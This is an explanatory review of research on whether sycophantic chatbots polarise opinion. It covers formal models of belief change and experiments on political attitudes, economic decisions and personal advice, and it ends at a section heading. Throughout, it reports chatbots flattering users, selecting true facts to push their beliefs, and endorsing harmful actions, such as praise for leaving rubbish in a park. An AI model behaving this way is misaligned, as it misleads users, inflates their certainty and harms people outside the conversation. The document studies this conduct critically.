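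Warning users works best against crude flattery. At high values of π, the warned user soon notices that the replies follow her own statements, stops trusting them and stays close to 50%. A chatbot that panders less often is harder to catch, and she has good reason to keep listening because some of its replies are honest. Selected true facts are also harder to detect than invented ones, which is probably why the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the inventive one did. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

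Real people may do worse than this ideal reasoner. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users who developed delusions during long chatbot conversations, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. Researchers could test this directly by telling some users about sycophancy, then measuring how much they discount agreeable answers and whether they discount selective answers as much as false ones.

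### Certainty without a wider gap

Chandra and colleagues' sycophantic strategy is extreme in that the chatbot always picks the most flattering fact available. Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a milder strategy in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their chatbot gives the user an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were true, and she takes it to be typical of the real world.

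With the two probabilities from the previous model, a user is 60% sure of answer A and 40% sure of answer B. When she voices A, the chatbot draws a fact as if A were true, and that fact supports A 60% of the time, compared with 40% when she voices B. Overall, she has a 52% chance of hearing a fact that supports A, which would raise her belief in A to about 69%, and a 48% chance of hearing one that supports B, which would lower it to 50%. Her average belief in A afterwards is still 60% (0.52 × 69% + 0.48 × 50%).

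Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. The chatbot presents facts exactly as often as the user's own beliefs predict, so those facts cannot shift users' beliefs on average. Individual users still end up certain, however. Of a hundred people who start 60% sure of A, about 60 will become convinced of A and about 40 of B, whichever is true.

If one group starts at 60% and the other at 40%, the gap between their averages stays at 20 points, even though attitude extremity and certainty rise to their maximum. Under Chandra and colleagues' stronger strategy, the same gap more than doubles. A slightly sycophantic chatbot could therefore make everyone more certain without widening the gap between the groups. But it would leave a gap that an unbiased chatbot would have closed by leading both groups to the truth, if the truth was among the answers they were considering.

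The main assumption is that users treat examples chosen to suit them as a fair sample. Researchers could test this by showing people the same evidence, telling some that a neutral source drew it at random and others that a chatbot picked it after reading their opinion, and comparing how far each group's opinions shift. Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction about certainty with a number puzzle, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares how people with opposite leanings change their views after talking to a chatbot.

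### Beliefs that fade

Users in both models keep every bit of confidence they gain. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a pull back towards the user's ordinary state of mind, which works much like forgetting. They measure belief as H, the logarithm of the odds, so that H = 0 means undecided. For a user with no prior bias, belief changes at the rate

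aH − 2r sinh(H).

The first term is the chatbot's feedback. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much flattery sways the user. The second term is the pull back, with strength r. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small but grows much faster than H as H increases, so the pull strengthens relative to the feedback as conviction increases.

If a is below 2r, the pull towards indecision outweighs the feedback, and the user always returns to indecision however often the chatbot flatters her. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and she settles on one side or the other. Forgetting also keeps her short of full certainty. Feedback 10% above the threshold leaves her about 68% sure, and feedback at twice the threshold about 90% sure.

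A threshold of this kind would make averages misleading. If most people ask a chatbot about politics occasionally and a few do so every evening, the occasional users may show no lasting change while the frequent users settle into opposing views. In the model, strong outside evidence can still reverse a settled belief. But if the chatbot selects true evidence to suit the user, that evidence becomes part of the feedback and makes the threshold easier to cross.

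Ghosh and colleagues chose illustrative values of a and r, and the real values could lie on either side of the threshold. Researchers could estimate the pull from the same follow-up surveys needed for the toy model, and the feedback by comparing people who talk to the chatbot more and less often.

### Averaging opinions with other people

All the users so far have been alone with their chatbots. The standard starting point for studying people who also talk to one another is a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, which *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) credits with founding the study of opinion in social networks. In each period, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to. If p is the list of opinions and T is the table of weights, then

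p(next period) = T × p(this period).

Suppose two friends hold opinions of 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and each period they both update, giving three-quarters of the weight to their own view and a quarter to the other's. After one period they are at 35 and 65, after two at 42.5 and 57.5, and they keep moving towards 50. A network of millions also converges on a single opinion, provided that everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and opinions don't move in a repeating cycle.

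Averaging therefore cannot cause polarisation. As *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) sets out, no opinion in such a model can leave the range of initial opinions. This also holds for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a variant in which people remain partly attached to their first opinion. Disagreement can last for ever in that variant, but nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start.

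A chatbot that merely repeats each user's view delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. If the two friends give half their weight to such a chatbot, they move only to 27.5 and 72.5 in the first period, and the gap between them shrinks by a quarter each period instead of by half. To drive people apart, a chatbot has to return a stronger version of the opinion it receives, or make people more certain, as it does in the Bayesian models. Researchers can check whether a chatbot strengthens opinions by asking readers to place the user's message and the chatbot's reply on the same scale.

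The result also depends on people continuing to talk to friends who disagree with them. If they stop discussing politics with those friends because the chatbot is more agreeable, some entries in T fall to zero. The network may then split into parts that don't influence each other, and each part converges on its own opinion.

### An AI that learns from its users

Real chatbots also learn from people, including people they have already influenced. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an AI to DeGroot's network. At the start everyone has one noisy but unbiased piece of information about an unknown number, and no more arrives afterwards. In each period the AI takes a weighted average m of people's current beliefs and blends it with its previous output a:

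a(next period) = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × m.

People then average the AI's output with what they hear from each other. A low ρ means the AI is retrained quickly on current opinion. Everyone still converges on a single belief, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask how far it is from the best estimate the population could have made, which is the plain average of all the original information.

Even without an AI, people who average the opinions they hear often end up far from the belief that their combined information supports. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority's information deserves two-thirds of the weight, but averaging gives it about 76%, because minority members hear much more from the majority than majority members hear from the minority. An AI trained mainly on majority opinion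 makes this worse. With groups of these sizes, it is certain to do so if the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight, and the error grows as the groups become more segregated. Favouring the minority in training doesn't reliably fix the problem, because it can overcorrect when the groups are either well mixed or very segregated.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the AI retrains too quickly, practically no single choice of training weights improves on having no AI in every network they consider. If it retrains slowly enough, such weights exist. Fast retraining feeds the AI opinions that it has just helped to distort, whereas slow retraining keeps more of the earlier, more varied information. Separate AIs for separate topics, each trained on the people who know about its topic, improve learning in every case the model covers.

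This model describes shared error, not polarisation, because its AI gives everyone the same output. A sycophantic chatbot gives different people different outputs, which removes one of the features that guarantee agreement in the model. The model also leaves out new evidence, which could correct a distorted consensus if it arrived regularly. Developers could measure how much of their training data earlier chatbots have influenced and how soon that data returns to the model. They could also compare each social group's share of the data with its share of the population.

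In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a similar loop can trap a population in a false belief even when new evidence keeps arriving. Each person in their model takes noisy measurements of some quantity and also consults an AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People assume that the AI's opinion is independent of their own, although it partly reflects theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it on.

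Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. If there are N − 1 people and one AI, a given amount of confidence comes back from a trip round the loop multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

When the product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone finds the truth. When it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence comes in at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest evidence are never corrected. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. All 15 simulated populations settled on a false value when the product was 1.1, and all approached the truth when it was 0.9. Qiu and colleagues point out that the product doesn't automatically exceed 1 in huge populations, because people give each person in a poll of millions less weight than each friend in a conversation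 with five.

The model predicts that everyone ends up with the same false belief. Qiu and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation where 100 copies of a small language model played people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four contested topics from an online debating forum. On one topic, the simulated people started in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all held the same view, close to one end of the scale. Attitude extremity rose while the gap between the camps disappeared, as in the earlier example where everybody moves to 80.

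Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over one year, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could examine. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts is also different from agreement, since two people on opposite sides of an argument about abortion may well use the same concepts.

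The assumption that people don't notice when a chatbot repeats their own opinions back to them needs testing. An experimenter could compare how far people revise their views after hearing from a chatbot and after hearing from a source they know to be independent. Qiu and colleagues also propose randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters what the chatbot tells each participant.

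The prediction changes if each person has a private, personalised AI. The condition for each pair becomes λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so at least one of the two has to trust the other more than itself. A chatbot that defers to its user fits that description fairly well. Each person would then be stuck with the errors in their own early evidence, and because those errors differ, people would settle on different beliefs.

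### Messages rewritten for the reader

Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, show when tailoring to each reader can divide a population whose members all hear from one another. In a mean-field model, the mathematics follows the average opinion of each group and ignores individuals. Here there are two groups, with opinions from −1 to 1. An intermediary, such as an AI that summarises what other people are saying, mixes everyone's messages and adapts the mixture to the reader. The message that reaches a group is

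tanh(β × [(1 − τ) × general mixture + τ × the group's own opinion]),

and the group's opinion then moves towards it. The tailoring, τ, runs from 0, where both groups get the same message, to 1, where each hears only its own view. The gain, β, is how strongly the intermediary amplifies what it passes on. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that multiplies small values by about β and never goes beyond −1 or 1.

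Suppose the groups are equally far from the middle on opposite sides, so that the general mixture is neutral. Each group then receives a message at about βτ times its own position. If βτ is below 1, the message is milder than the group's opinion and draws it inwards, whereas if βτ is above 1, the message is stronger and pushes the group outwards. Polarisation therefore becomes possible once βτ passes 1, even though everyone's messages go into the same mixture.

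A polarised state may not last, however. With β = 2, one first appears at τ = 0.5, but until τ reaches about 0.62, the slightest imbalance between the groups moves both to the same side. Above 0.62 the division is stable. At τ = 0.7, for example, groups that start at 0.6 and −0.5 end at about 0.81 and −0.81, but groups that start at 0.3 and 0.1 both end near 0.96. The groups' starting opinions therefore determine whether the same intermediary divides them or unites them at an extreme.

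Without amplification (β of 1 or less), βτ cannot exceed 1 and no amount of tailoring divides the groups. This agrees with the finding that an echo only slows averaging. An intermediary that softened messages or looked for common ground would have the opposite effect to amplification, and Michaud and Jansson stress that personalisation does not have to polarise people.

Other causes of division reduce the amount of tailoring needed to divide the groups. If people hear more from their own group, so that a quarter of the difference between the groups remains after mixing, division at β = 2 starts at about τ = 0.33 instead of 0.5. People's preference for congenial information also adds to the effect. The outcome also depends on where the AI acts. A writing assistant that makes everyone's posts more strident before they enter the mixture divides the groups only if each group mainly reads its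 own posts.

The model has no outside events, and nothing draws people back to their initial opinions, so a small push can keep moving opinions until they reach the limits of the scale. It also gives each group a single opinion, which leaves out the moderates who might keep the two groups closer together. Researchers could estimate τ by having a chatbot present the same source material to readers with different views and comparing its outputs. To estimate β, they would need to compare the strength of those outputs with that of the sources and of the readers' own opinions. To test whether the predicted division follows, they would also need to record what each person read and how their opinions changed afterwards.

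In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged people, AI agents or a mix of both on a grid of 25 positions. Participants passed on and revised statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. After eight rounds, the variance of opinion was 0.45 in the network of people and 0.20 in the network of half people and half AI. It averaged 0.36 across repeated runs with AI alone. The mixed network's low variance suggests convergence rather than polarisation, but Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They also asked participants to choose and revise statements to reflect what the group would probably agree with, which encourages consensus. To study sycophancy, a similar experiment could let each person consult a private chatbot between rounds and vary how strongly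 the chatbot favours its user's views.

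## Experiments on opinions and decisions

Every model of agreeable chatbots has to assume how far one conversation moves a person who already leans one way. Researchers have begun to measure this, but two of the most relevant studies seem to contradict each other. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University, found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it favoured each user's side. Both results may well be right, because the experiments tested different chatbots on different kinds of question.

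### Political opinions

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. They rated both again after a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four conversations. The sycophantic version of the chatbot was instructed to validate the participant's view, the disagreeable version was instructed to question it and raise other perspectives, and the unprompted version had no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs, so they also spent time with an AI but learned nothing new about gun control. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

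*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, a 2.68-point shift would move a supporter of gun control from 80 to just under 83. If an opponent moved the same distance from 20 towards 0, the gap between them would grow from 60 points to about 65. The gap probably did widen in the experiments, because the chatbot agreed with whoever was talking to it and the samples had fairly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but a rise in average extremity doesn't prove it.

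The unprompted chatbot is the closest of the three to what people use at home. It did not make attitudes significantly more extreme than the conversation about pets did, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann also read this work as showing that standard models had no effect on any of the four political issues. But the result does not prove that there was no effect, because with about 270 people in each group, the first experiment could detect shifts of two or three points but could easily miss a shift of a few tenths of a point.

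A third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), separated the effect of a sycophantic chatbot validating the user from the effect of it supplying facts that favour the user's side. Some participants talked to a sycophantic or disagreeable chatbot that gave facts, and others to one that simply agreed or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

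This fits the Bayesian models in which a chatbot misleads people by choosing which true facts to present. It also suggests that removing the compliments without changing the selection of facts would make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less polarising. But the comparison is between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, so some of the difference may come from opposing facts making people's views more moderate, rather than supporting facts making them more extreme.

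Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. That probably makes a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts more effective, because people discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a chatbot as politically biased, and those people rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 SD in the more strongly treated group. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The work had not yet been peer reviewed when Hedrih (2026) described it in January 2026 in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

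### Economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions rather than political opinions. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults from Prolific each completed ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most of the choices had real money at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick problems likely to produce a particular result.

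Each participant read about the problem, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without a chatbot. In the rest, they first discussed the problem for two and a half to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The conversation opened with a ready-made message that described the problem and stated the participant's leaning, and only about one in seven people edited it. The baseline chatbot was told to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one was given the same instructions and was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

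To check whether the baseline chatbot was sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 possible arguments across the 30 tasks and had a language model mark which ones came up in each conversation. Human raters who read a sample of the conversations gave similar ratings. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. In each of the 30 tasks, it was on average more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

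Even so, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in final choices between people who leaned towards the higher choice and people who leaned towards the lower one. The gap was 1.03 SD among people who decided alone, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. After talking to the chatbot, people who leaned high chose 0.11 SD lower than those who decided alone, and people who leaned low chose 0.10 SD higher.

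The gap narrowed across many kinds of problem. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the narrowing was significant at the lenient 10% level. The gap widened at that level in only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result among 30 could easily be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between those with and without a correct answer.

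The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three tasks offered only two options, such as whether or not to cooperate with a partner. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option picks it, almost any change of mind, even a random one, narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with people's certainty about which option was best, the average narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD.

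About 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's arguments favoured the user, and nearly all the narrowing disappeared. The gap was 0.03 SD smaller than among people who decided alone, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.34). Sycophancy did have an effect, since the gap was significantly wider than among people who talked to the baseline chatbot. But even a chatbot instructed to make people more confident in their first inclination didn't leave them further apart than people who decided alone.

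Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 experts recruited through mailing lists for experimental economics, decision research and human–computer interaction. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. However, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap in people's choices, and only 10.0% expected a narrowing as large as the real one. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and computer scientists no better than economists. Most of the experts who expected a narrowing thought that flattery would backfire. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work against the narrowing.

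### How agreeable advice can narrow a gap

Suppose someone is inclined to put most of their savings into a stock fund and has already thought of three reasons to do so. A chatbot lists those three reasons and two against. Although 60% of the answer supports the user's view, only the objections are new to them, so the answer may well make them more cautious. Someone inclined towards a savings account gets three reasons for the account and two against, and becomes a little bolder. The two users end up closer together, even though each heard mostly agreement.

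Something like this seems to happen in one of the published conversations. A participant leaned towards keeping most of the $1,000 in savings. The chatbot agreed that peace of mind was worth a lot, but also suggested putting a small part in the fund, perhaps a fifth. The participant liked the idea and invested $200. It is impossible to know what the participant would have done alone, but a friendly answer like this could move a cautious investor towards the middle.

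Sycophancy reduces this flow of information by leaving fewer objections in the answer. Between the two chatbots, the gap narrowed by roughly 0.18 SD less when the share of arguments supporting the user rose from 62% to 77%. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot with evenly balanced arguments would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 SD, and one with about 80% of its arguments favouring the user would not have narrowed it at all. These figures are only illustrative, because Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a balanced chatbot and their extra instruction changed the tone as well as the arguments. They do show that the same chatbot can reduce polarisation compared with no advice and increase it compared with balanced advice.

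Several results support the idea that people were learning something. In tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 SD. The gap also narrowed more among people who had got a comprehension question wrong (by 0.36 SD, against 0.19 for the others). This would make sense if the chatbot was explaining things they hadn't understood, though the difference could be due to chance. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on the gap better than agreement or flattery did. Rathje and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about political attitudes, which makes it more credible that a chatbot's choice of facts matters more than its warmth.

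Other explanations fit less well. If people had reacted against the flattery, more flattery should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite. If the conversation had merely given people more time to think, the gap should have narrowed more in tasks where they took longer, and it didn't. Random noise in people's choices can shrink a gap, particularly in the tasks with two options, but it wouldn't have made their answers more accurate. People may also partly discount a chatbot's agreement if they expect it to agree with everyone. The experiment doesn't test this directly. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI were affected about as much as everyone else, but they had no warning about this chatbot.

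### Certainty without discovery

People can become more sure of themselves even as the gap narrows. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot raised people's certainty that they had chosen well by 0.14 SD in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 SD in tasks without one. Some of the extra certainty was justified in tasks with a correct answer, because people's answers improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't always significant.

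Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a puzzle in which extra certainty was mostly unjustified. It was a version of a classic task in which people try to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. Many people guess that the numbers must go up by two, but the actual rule was only that all three must be even. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then supplied further examples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

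Every new example obeyed the true rule, but the experiment varied how the chatbot chose them. One version was instructed to offer an example that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 if the guess was "up by two". Another was instructed to offer an example that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third presented even numbers from a random list, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about how to choose.

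| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the default chatbot, people became slightly more confident, and hardly any of them found the rule. These results were statistically equivalent to those for the chatbot told to confirm every guess. With random examples, about 70% of people still failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so they knew they hadn't found it. A fifth version had instructions to praise the user but none about examples. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the default chatbot, which again suggests that warm language matters less than the choice of evidence.

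These results partly support Batista and Griffiths' mathematical model, in which examples chosen to suit the user make them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. But the puzzle has little to do with politics and the participants weren't in opposing camps, so the experiment doesn't measure polarisation. It also had no group that worked without a chatbot. Participants using the default chatbot did much worse than those given random examples, but people might have done equally badly on their own, since they tend to test examples that fit their first guess.

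Ordinary chatbots improved accuracy in one experiment and seemed to hold it back in the other, perhaps because the experiments used different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the chatbot with no help, on problems such as a tax calculation where it could work out part of the answer. Batista and Griffiths compared it with unbiased evidence, on a puzzle where participants depended on the examples it selected. People may well answer more accurately with an ordinary chatbot than with no help, but less accurately than with an impartial source.

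### Comparing like with like

The experiments on political opinions and economic decisions look much less contradictory when the results for ordinary chatbots are separated from those for chatbots told to agree.

| | Rathje and colleagues: political opinions | Conlon and Schwardmann: economic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | No significant rise in attitude extremity | Gap narrowed by 0.22 SD |
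| Chatbot told to agree | Attitude extremity rose by 2.68 points | No significant change in the gap |
| Chatbot told to disagree | Attitude extremity fell by 2.28 points | Not tested |
| Comparison group | Chatted about cats and dogs | Had no chat |
| Outcome | Distance of opinions from the midpoint | Distance between the average choices of the two sides |

Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot polarised people on average. In both, instructing the chatbot to agree with the user shifted results towards polarisation. The studies differ mainly in the net effect, as these instructions made political opinions more extreme but only cancelled the narrowing in the economic tasks.

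Familiarity with the subject could explain this. Americans have heard arguments about abortion and gun control for years, so a chatbot has few new objections to offer them. The participants in the economic experiment had first seen each problem only a few minutes earlier, and one point they had overlooked could easily change their minds. Many people also see their view on abortion as part of who they are, but few see a tax estimate that way. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or self-image is involved. The experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues are consistent with this, although they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one rather than with no chatbot.

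Incentives may also matter. A bonus for an accurate forecast gives people a reason to listen to objections, and they get no such bonus for accurate views on immigration. The economic experiment also included unpaid tasks, but these differed from the paid ones in other ways, so they don't show whether incentives made a difference.

The two studies also define polarisation differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure is closer to the strict meaning, but their groups last only as long as a task. Two people who lean towards different answers about a stock fund don't belong to rival camps or distrust each other, and they may lean the same way on the next problem. Rathje and colleagues measured attitude extremity, which reflects the gap between groups less directly, but they measured it on issues where lasting camps exist. Neither result shows whether chatbots change how much Democrats and Republicans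 dislike each other.

An experiment could settle much of this by asking the same people both kinds of question, using the same chatbots and including a control group that has no chat. If the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap on an unfamiliar local planning dispute but not on abortion, that would support the familiarity explanation. If it narrowed the gap on both, the political experiment was probably too small to detect the effect. That result would also fit the argument of the Financial Times' data editor, summarised in Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026), that chatbots tend to draw users towards mainstream and expert opinion.

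### How much sycophancy companies supply and users want

To check whether their baseline chatbot resembled the ones people use, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 ready-made opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy had risen slowly since 2024, and the rise was small enough that it could be chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to reach the more sycophantic chatbot's level.

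The comparison covers only models available by spring 2026, and only their first replies to people about whom they had no information. The grader found no arguments in about a quarter of the replies, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as evenly balanced. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that their reassuring result came from choosing an unusually neutral chatbot.

Companies could make their chatbots more sycophantic if customers rewarded them for it. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. But few companies are considering a disagreeable chatbot, so an ordinary one is a more realistic comparison. Participants in the economic experiment liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points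 lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Together, these results suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, which would give companies little commercial reason to increase or reduce it.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people turn to chatbots mainly on the questions where the advice polarises them. Before most tasks, they asked participants whether they would rather use a conversation on that problem or save it for a later one. Participants wanted help most with complex problems and those with a correct answer, and less with moral ones. The gap narrowed at least as much in the tasks where they wanted help as in the others. It also narrowed more among participants who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. But about two-thirds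 of the sample used AI that often, so this result provides little evidence about the small minority who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

### The limits of a single paid session

All these studies measured people within a single session, mostly within minutes of a conversation, so we can't use them to estimate the persistence figure that the toy model's long-run results depend on. Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether their effect changed over the ten tasks and found no clear trend. But each task concerned a new problem, so the results don't show what happens when someone returns to the same subject repeatedly.

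The relative effects of a chatbot's information and its agreement could change over repeated conversations. The first conversation about rent control may well contain an objection that the user had never considered. By the tenth, the user has probably heard the main objections, while the chatbot can keep agreeing indefinitely. If so, short experiments would measure the depolarising effect of new information at its strongest and miss most of the polarising effect of agreement. The opposite is also possible, because people may get bored with praise and come to rely on the chatbot mainly for facts. To find out, an experiment would have to bring the same people back to the same question for several weeks.

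The chatbots in these experiments also knew little about their users. In the economic experiment, the chatbot learned only the user's leaning and whatever the user typed in about three minutes. Researchers at Penn State, like Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that a stored user profile tends to make models more agreeable. If a profile also raised the share of supporting arguments, a real assistant might be closer to the point where the narrowing disappears. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary models fall well short of that point, but their finding applies to models without such a profile.

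Paid participants don't choose their topics, and payment gives them a reason to have conversations they would otherwise skip. Conlon and Schwardmann paid a bonus to people whose chats were engaged and on topic. At home, a user can ignore an objection, ask for arguments on only one side or close the window. The sample in the economic experiment was also better educated than American adults as a whole, with 59% holding a degree compared with 34%. Participants also formed their opinions separately, so the results leave out any influence between users and the people they talk to.

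Experiments of this size would miss very small effects even if they were realistic in every other way. The toy model's push of 1% would move someone 30 points from the midpoint by only 0.3 points. If people's changes in extremity have an SD of 10 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 17,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Rathje and colleagues' first experiment had about 270 per group. The economic experiment is precise enough to rule out that its ordinary chatbot immediately widened the gap, averaged over its tasks. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the margin of error still allows a widening of up to about 0.04 SD, roughly 4% of the original gap.

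## Experiments on conflicts, friendships and reliance

Chatbots could also affect society beyond politics. Cheng and colleagues collected Reddit posts, including one by someone who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park after finding no bins. The top human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was commendable. The person who posted may have liked that answer, but whoever had to deal with the bags had no chance to rate it.

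Advice about quarrels can harm outsiders in the same way. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, much of the harm falls on her and on their parents, who now have to invite them separately. Users' clicks and raters' choices don't measure this harm, which could add up across millions of users even if they were all satisfied. Many people already ask for such advice. In a survey of 5,001 single Americans that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly half of those under 30 had asked an AI about relationships.

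### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured social sycophancy in 11 models by counting how often they approved of something the user had done or planned to do. According to the summary of the *Science* paper, the models did so "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. In an earlier preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covers 3,027 requests for personal advice, people approved in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models in 77% to 94%, or about 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, and the models approved about 2.2 times as often as people did. The figure of 49 also covers a set of Reddit posts, according to Stanford University (2026).

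Most replies took no clear position, and the main figures exclude them. If they are included, the models explicitly approved in about 25% of replies and people in about 12%. The gap between models and people then shrinks to 13 points, and two of the models approved no more often than people did.

The human replies were mostly top-voted Reddit comments, with a few from professional columnists. Strangers have no friendship to protect, so they may be blunter than the people a user would normally ask. Researchers would need to compare chatbots' advice with that of friends and relatives to find out whether chatbots are replacing honest advice with flattery.

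The Reddit posts came from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, but they had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have given about 50%. The models often disagreed with the forum, but to show that they were biased towards the user, the study would have to compare this figure with their error rate on posts whose writers were in the right.

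In a third test, the models approved of 47% of harmful actions on average, counting only replies that took a clear position. One user, for example, was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's model. There was no human figure for comparison. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models.

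### Willingness to apologise

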